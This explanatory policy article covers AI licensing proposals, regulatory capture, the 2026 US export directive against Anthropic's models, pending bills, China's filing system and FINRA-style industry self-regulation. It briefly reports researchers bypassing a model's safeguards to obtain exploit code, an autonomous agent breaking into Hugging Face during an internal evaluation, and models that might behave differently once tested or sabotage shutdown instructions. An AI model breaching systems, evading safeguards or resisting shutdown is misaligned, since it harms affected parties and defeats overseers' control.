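# Licensing AI systems and organisations: fee models, certification and the risk of regulatory capture

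## What a licence is, and how licensing came into AI policy

AI licensing is regulation that bars a company from building, releasing or examining certain AI systems without an authority's permission. Most proposals target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no statute requiring such a licence, though it has several bills and a voluntary accord between the President and the largest companies. In June 2026, the government forced two models off the market despite having no licensing statute.

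The dispute is about whether to license AI at all, who should hold the power to license, what a licence should apply to, and who should pay for the examination. It is harder to follow because people use "licence", "registration" and "certification" almost interchangeably.

### Licence, registration, certification, accreditation

The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask what each one lets an authority stop.

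A licence is permission to do something that is unlawful without it. The authority that issues it can refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it, and so can stop the activity before it starts or at any time afterwards. A pub landlord who sells beer without a licence, for example, breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traces English pub licensing to an act of 1552. Wheeler points out that a licence both excludes everyone who lacks one and lets the authority tell the holder how to behave.

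Registration is only a duty to notify. Someone who opens a café in England must register with the local council, and the council cannot refuse. It can later inspect the kitchen and close it if it is filthy, but that power comes from hygiene law and does not depend on the register. AI policy writing often blurs the difference between registration and licensing. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system in which developers "register" with a government body, which then requires certain practices of them. This is a licence only if the body can refuse to register a developer.

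A certificate is a statement by an examiner that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Lacking one does not by itself prevent a sale. A coffee roaster without the Fairtrade mark, for example, can still sell coffee, just not under the mark. If a legislature makes the certificate a condition of sale, the examiner's refusal works much like the refusal of a licence. Wheeler's favourite example from the FCC is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that had to meet the agency's technical criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal.

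Accreditation is one level up, with a body vouching for the examiner's competence. For example, accrediting bodies examine the colleges that examine students. An American college that loses its accreditation can keep teaching, but its students lose access to federal loans and grants. Accreditation in AI would determine which firms can present themselves as qualified to evaluate a model.

### What a licence can attach to

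A system licence covers one AI model or product. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

An organisational licence covers a company and is based on its controls, staff and safety processes. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar scheme, modelled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and all charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval, so the framework includes a system licence too. It does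 not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many firms would need a charter.

A government can also license the examiners. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a bill under which a Commerce Department official would license private verifiers, called independent verification organisations.

The type of licence matters most when the authority refuses to grant it. Refusing a system licence keeps one model off the market, while refusing an organisational licence bars the company from the business. If the authority refuses to license an examiner, the developer has to find a different one.

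A government also has to choose when to require a licence. Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training, and deployment) and notes that a government could require a licence at any or all of them. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to put it on sale. He argues against waiting until the last stage because a rival state could steal a powerful model from a badly secured cluster before anyone had applied to deploy it.

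### Regulatory capture

Companies have reason to influence any body that can refuse them a licence, which is why licensing raises worries about regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can do things for firms that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few companies with a great deal at stake will also organise more readily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler tested the theory on occupational licensing, among other cases.

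On this account, a large company that asks for a licensing regime is acting as expected, and the request is itself grounds for suspicion. But under a loose reading of the theory, anything an industry likes counts as capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). For them, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore give some account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the rules still do some good, but less than they could. Abolition is a sensible remedy only for strong capture, where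 the public would be better off with no regulation at all.

Influence alone meets none of these conditions. Regulators need information that only developers have, and a company that supplies it may well make a rule better. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked closely with the US government as officials developed the approach behind an executive order of 2 June 2026. That is plainly influence. It would be capture if the order came out worse for the public as a result of Anthropic's efforts. (Ten days after the President signed it, the same government cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models, which is at least awkward for a simple version of the charge.)

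Wheeler's account of broadcast licences is a closer example of regulatory capture. The FCC originally attached expectations about fairness, competition and diversity of voices to the licences. He writes that these expectations weakened or disappeared at the industry's request, until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them. He writes as an insider who was well placed to see this, but he does not trace particular decisions to particular lobbying.

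### From the 2023 hearing to the June 2026 order

Licensing entered mainstream American AI policy on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, also testified and called for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. The FDA approves products, so Marcus was describing a system licence, while Altman's "effort" could mean a model, a training run or a company.

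That September, the two senior senators on the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that called for a licensing regime for advanced models. Congress never turned it into law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation and actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Consistent with that shift, the executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

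One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the company received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

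A report from Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards triggered the order. They had induced the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an interest as the company under the order, says it then tested weaker models, including competitors', and found they could do the same. The government restored access to Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable's users regained access the next day.

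Congress had passed no AI licensing statute, but the directive was formally a licence requirement under the export regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the device used, an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item.

The weak point is the word "export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable sees only its answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as release. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers in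 bulk. The essay still describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges it.

The order ended in a way that looked even more like licensing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence, and listed its commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the letter, and also reports that OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

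So the government had refused, set conditions and approved without a published standard for either company to meet. Anthropic objected to the missing procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Altman objected instead to the government "picking the customers".

### The legal position on 4 December 2026

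No federal statute makes it unlawful to train or release an AI model without a licence. The June executive order told agencies to design a framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before a release, but Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes that framework as voluntary. The accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, and it relies largely on internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Export control is the only instrument that has stopped a release, and although the Commerce Department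 has dropped the June export requirement, it still has the power to impose one.

The bills in Congress would change this to very different degrees. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. On that description, the Secretary's veto would be a little weaker than a licence, because a developer that met the bill's standards could go ahead if the Secretary did nothing, whereas under MONITOR it would have to wait. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, but developers would not need permission beforehand. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband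 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the present Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. AP also found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should displace state rules, known as pre-emption. A licensing statute in 2027 is possible, but it would need either the President's consent or many Republican votes.

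The proposals fall into four broad positions. TechCentral reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in July by proposing a standards body funded by the AI companies. The FRONTIER Act calls for licensed verifiers. Wheeler rejects licences but wants a new federal agency to set and enforce standards for everyone. Actual bills mix these positions. MONITOR, for example, combines government approval of models with testing by private verifiers.

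| Position | Who decides | What needs a licence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | A government agency (for the largest firms in Jayapal's framework, Congress) | Models, developers or both | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| Industry-funded body | A standards body under government oversight | Models, at first through voluntary review | The AI companies |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government chooses who may examine; the verifiers assess developers | The verifiers | Usually the developer, as the verifier's client |
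| No licence | Nobody in advance; courts and regulators act on harm or on breaches of general rules | Nothing | Taxpayers for enforcement, developers for their own compliance |

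## The case for a public agency that licenses developers and models

The first argument for a public agency is that licensing moves the burden of proof from whoever thinks a model is dangerous to the company that wants to release it.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that developers should have to demonstrate before deployment that a high-risk AI system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and correctable. They argue that regulators have relied too much on acting after harm occurs, when the people injured often have little chance of redress. Their proposal covers high-risk AI in general, not only frontier models.

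The usual alternative to licensing is liability, where companies release what they like and pay for any damage. This works for car crashes, because an insurer can cover the repairs and hospital bills, but much less well for an engineered pandemic. No AI company could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one. Supporters of licensing may still want liability as well. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the most dangerous systems, as well as safety guarantees before anyone develops or deploys them.

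American drug regulation has a similar origin. In 1937, the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common strep-throat drug after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Supporters of AI licensing want a similar law before AI causes deaths. They can also point out that a model, unlike the bottles, cannot be collected once its weights are on the internet.

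Supporters also argue that only a state can prohibit a release. An auditor can withhold its signature and an industry body can expel a member, but neither can make a release unlawful unless a statute gives its decision that effect. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that government-approved private firms could eventually do the testing. But it wants the government to test first, because no market of independent assessors exists yet, and to keep its own authority to act after that. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

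A veto also changes what companies do long before the regulator uses it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime that combines compulsory testing with a veto based on the results. The regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would otherwise have gathered, so the company runs more tests. Drug companies also earn more from their new products than from their old ones, so they want the regulator to trust them when they submit the next one. AI developers replace their products even faster, so they should feel this pressure at least as strongly.

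An evaluation puts much less pressure on developers if it cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one blueprint for this reason. Under it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would do little to hold up releases.

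Some supporters add that the United States already has a permission system, but one without rules. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. The June order against Anthropic and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 both fit that description. If the government is going to block releases anyway, companies would at least know from a statute what they have to show.

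### Development licences and deployment licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earliest detailed discussions of licensing frontier models. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that an author did not necessarily endorse every claim. It argues that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly.

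They thought the government would need safety standards, reporting duties that let it see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Options for enforcement included licensing and a supervisory authority that would punish companies for breaking the standards without requiring approval in advance. If the government chose licensing, it could license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models.

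A deployment licence is permission to put a finished model into use. The regulator can test the model and decide based on what it does. A development licence is permission to train the model. Because there is nothing to test yet, the regulator has to judge the company's security, its plans and its forecasts of what the model will be able to do. It will sometimes be wrong and delay models that would have been harmless.

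Accepting that burden makes sense because some harms occur before deployment. These include theft, as Smith argued, and damage that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A licence that applied only at public release would not have prevented it.

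Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, not just those shown to have them, because many precautions have to come before anyone knows whether a model has them. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Later proposals mostly define the models they cover by the amount of computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

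### One scheme from application to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* bases most of its procedure on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The procedure requires permission both to train a model and to deploy it.

A company planning to train a model using more computing power than the legal threshold would first need a training authorisation from the regulator. The authorisation would describe the model, set a timetable and estimate how the model's capabilities will develop during training. The regulator would also verify that the company has put the agreed safety and security measures in place.

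While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and the company agree on the tests it will have to pass. The regulator draws up a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. For example, if the model must not help a novice make a pathogen, the company would have to design an experiment that could show that it doesn't. Agreeing on the tests before training ends makes it harder for the company to pick ones it already knows the finished model will pass.

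After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. The regulator issues a deployment card only if the model meets every requirement. The card lists the conditions under which the company may lawfully deploy the model and includes instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

A licence also has to be revocable. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA can order new warnings, require further trials or take a drug off the market. Withdrawing an AI model is fairly easy when the developer runs it on its own servers, as Anthropic showed in June by switching off Fable and Mythos. It is much harder when the developer has published the weights, because revoking the licence stops the developer from distributing the model but does not stop people who already have copies from sharing them.

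ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a broader scheme with an explicit shutdown power. ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants an independent agency with commissioners from both parties, possibly funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA partly is. A board of experts within the agency could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or application. There would be three kinds of licence:

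- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The applicant would have to submit plans for managing risks, including how it would shut the system down.
- A compute licence for any data centre or cloud provider that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. The holder would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are.
- An application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one with a licence and added no significant capabilities.

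A data centre running at full capacity at 10^17 operations a second would need about three years to reach 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many centres that could not train a regulated model alone in any practical time. That makes sense if the worry is a developer who splits a training run between several centres, but it also covers companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. ControlAI would go further and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. AP reports that today's frontier models already write their own internal code, so the ban could outlaw much current practice, depending on its wording.

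Several of these ideas have since reached Congress, though not necessarily from these papers. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would make developers put any model trained with more than 10^26 operations through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that they would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. As described there, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but does not clearly require their models to pass, so the requirement is weaker than the deployment card.

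Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. The closest match is in the SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. It would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. This addresses the first of the five difficulties that *Certified Safe* lists, which is that a developer could use an unapproved model internally.

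### Does AI meet the conditions for FDA-style approval?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions approval regulation needs to work, drawing on how the FDA regulates medicines. They assessed frontier AI against these conditions in 2024, and most of their conclusions still hold.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can tell what the product is | A molecule | Partly. Anyone who retrains a model or builds new software around it can change its risks |
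| The regulator knows which companies to regulate | Yes, partly because they have to claim patents | Yes for the few frontier developers, less so for companies that adapt their models |
| Tests can measure the risk | Yes, with large trials and known side effects | No for catastrophic risks |
| The regulator can see whether a company ran the tests | Mostly, since trials are on record and involve outside hospitals | Only as far as developers allow |
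| The regulator can see that development is under way | Mostly, since a secret drug is hard to sell | Mostly, while training needs huge data centres |
| The industry and the institutions around it help | Yes, with a manageable number of firms, plus doctors and insurers | Partly. There are few developers, but no comparable professions |

The first condition is hard to apply because a regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. If the definition is too broad, every update needs approval, but if it is too narrow, a developer can get a weak model approved and then strengthen it. The FRONTIER Act would leave this to a Commerce Department official, who would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

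Testing is the biggest gap. Drug regulators have measured liver damage for decades, and a trial with thousands of patients usually shows how often a drug causes it. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model helps cause a catastrophe. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but the testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

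A regulator also needs enough staff to check compliance. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requirements once a drug is on sale. In one study of drugs it approved in 2008, only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised were complete five years later.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to approval regulation are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not think these rule it out. Drug regulation started in 1906 with no general veto over new medicines. Regulators gained that veto in 1938 and a requirement for proof of effectiveness only in 1962, as the science of clinical trials improved. AI regulation could develop in the same way, with reporting duties first and a veto later.

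Those who favour waiting acknowledge that the most severe failures could be hard to recover from. Supporters of licensing conclude that a regulator needs a veto before the science is ready. Critics object that a regulator without good tests will refuse arbitrarily. The June order is an example. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same things as Fable, and there was no agreed test to settle whether that mattered. Regulators could partly answer this objection by starting with licence conditions that do not depend on predicting catastrophes. An inspector can already check whether a company protects its weights, keeps records of its tests and reports incidents.

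### China's filing system

China already runs something close to a licensing system for chatbots and other generative AI services. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service is offered to the public and could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials test the model and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing, so the process works as a system licence, although its official name, *bei'an* ("filing"), suggests registration. A company that builds an app on a model already on file goes through a lighter procedure with the regulator's local office.

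The technical standard TC260-003, from February 2024, shows what the reviewers look for. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial violations, breaches of individual rights and unreliable answers. The company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it ought to answer. (The upper limit is there because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.)

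By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 AI services, and three months later the total was 346. So a state can review hundreds of AI services without shutting down the market. But the Chinese reviewers have an easier job than an American agency would, because they mainly check what a model says. It is much easier to test whether an answer is politically acceptable than whether a model could escape its developer's control. The Chinese system also shows a danger of licensing, which is that a government with the power to refuse unsafe models may also use it to refuse models for political reasons.

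### Who could block a model in the United States

Nearly all the American proposals of 2026 would give someone the power to stop a model, but they differ on who holds that power and what must be shown before it is used.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what showing | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | None needed; the developer must obtain approval | Yes |
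| Jayapal's charter framework | Federal authorities | None needed; a high-risk system must demonstrate its safety | Yes |
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency similar to the FAA | The model is unsafe | Yes, if approval has to come first |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Not quite |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | The government judges the model unsafe | No, as described so far |
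| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Only for verifiers |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | A dangerous incident has happened | No |

The last column is based on what happens if the government does nothing. Developers have to wait to release a model that needs a licence, but they can release any other model.

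The agency that Amodei called for in June would work like the FAA, which has to certify an aircraft type before an airline can fly it. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is much narrower. According to Reuters, which cited a report in Politico, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington.

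Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine developers and their models periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The word "imminent" makes this standard hard to meet, because a pre-release test can show that a model is able to help with an attack but rarely shows that somebody is about to carry one out. The evidence behind the June order consisted of some software vulnerabilities and code to exploit one of them, and it would probably not have met the standard. The draft would also bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. The Commerce Department issued the June order, so whether the draft would prevent a repeat depends on whether the department could still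 use its export powers.

Anthropic is asking for rules that would apply to itself, and it recently experienced a suspension without such rules in place. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes this conflict of interest and calls the thresholds high. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as one.

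The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also requires an imminent risk, but it leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development and seek penalties if the company refused to comply.

The Senate draft comes from Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court after its model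 was blocked, whereas Anthropic's draft would involve the court beforehand. In September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a licence without being one. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties and a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power would start almost at once, so until the rest of the bill took effect, the Act would mainly be a power to stop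 dangerous models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government only a power to stop AI systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so the government might first tell a company to disable one capability or limit access. Broadband Breakfast reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. That breach began in a structured test with an unreleased model, and OpenAI disclosed it two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

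## The case for an industry-funded body that polices its members

Under the American proposals above, the government or a court decides whether to block a model. AI companies could instead pay for a body that sets rules for them and checks that they comply. Supporters usually point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, not-for-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

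### How FINRA works

Under federal law, most firms that buy and sell securities for the public must belong to FINRA. FINRA can refuse an applicant or expel a member, and a firm outside it cannot do most brokerage business, so membership works as an organisational licence. Individual brokers must also pass exams and register. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

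FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them and punishes violations. In 2025, it carried out 970 examinations of firms that it chose on the basis of risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that started from a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry, suspended another 235, suspended four firms and expelled one. It also reported $77.6 million in fines. (FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives a slightly lower figure, $74.2 million.)

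A regulator that lived on fines would have a reason to look for offences. FINRA therefore leaves fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets pay. It can spend the money only on certain things, such as investor education and new technology, and only with approval from its board or finance committee. Its operating revenue comes from other sources:

| Source | What FINRA charges for | Revenue in 2025 |
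|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | Each firm's revenue, trading, staff and branches | $990.9 million, after rebates |
| User fees | Particular services, such as exams, registrations and reviews of advertisements | $386.5 million |
| Contracts | Mainly work for stock exchanges and running a central record of trades | $285.6 million |

The regulatory fees are a levy, meaning a regular charge that does not depend on any decision about the firm. In 2025 they came to only about 13 cents for every $100 of members' revenue, which InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* puts at $776.8 billion in total.

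FINRA aims to break even over time, and in 2025 its board approved $150 million in rebates to members after trading and industry revenues rose. The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026) describes the larger of the two payments. FINRA's staff also fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, largely through voluntary buyouts. This does not show that supervision got worse, but any self-regulator with a surplus has to choose between spending it on supervision and returning it to the firms it supervises. FINRA also has a $2.3 billion reserve, enough to cover more than a year of spending. Its members therefore could not quickly leave it short of money, whereas a new AI body would start without such a reserve.

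FINRA's board includes people from member firms and from outside the industry. The public members must outnumber the industry members, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA has to file its rules and fee changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. For example, the fee increases in FINRA's 2026 budget (FINRA, 2026) come from a plan that its board approved in 2024 and then filed with the SEC. Most rule changes need the SEC's approval. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. It also examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay.

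An industry-funded regulator can miss misconduct even when it has a supervisor. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites research by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found only 18 investment bankers who had been sanctioned, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. We can't infer from the count alone how much misconduct FINRA missed, but it would be surprising if there had been none in bankers' main line of work for six years.

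### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release. He gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

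The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Its developer would voluntarily share the model for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and could include checks for deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with the national security tests.

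Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market, which would turn the voluntary review into a system licence. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready, or what law would make them compulsory. The executive order of June 2026 disclaims any authority to require licences, so Congress would probably have to act. The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would technically have taken part.

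Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money. He wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he does not say that they should form a majority, as public members do on FINRA's board.

Models below the frontier would be exempt, and he gives models from start-ups and academia as examples. The exemption depends on what a model can do, not who made it, so a start-up whose model crossed the threshold would need a review. The review requirement would also cover foreign models and models with published weights. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

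### Why let the companies pay?

Most of the people who know how to test a frontier model already work for the companies that build them. Hassabis argues that the body would need a lot of money to hire such people and buy computing power for large-scale tests. FINRA shows that an industry can fund such a staff. In 2024, it spent about $1.1 billion on pay and benefits for roughly 4,200 employees, or around $260,000 each, at no cost to taxpayers. Congress could give a public agency as much, but it could also cut its budget the following year.

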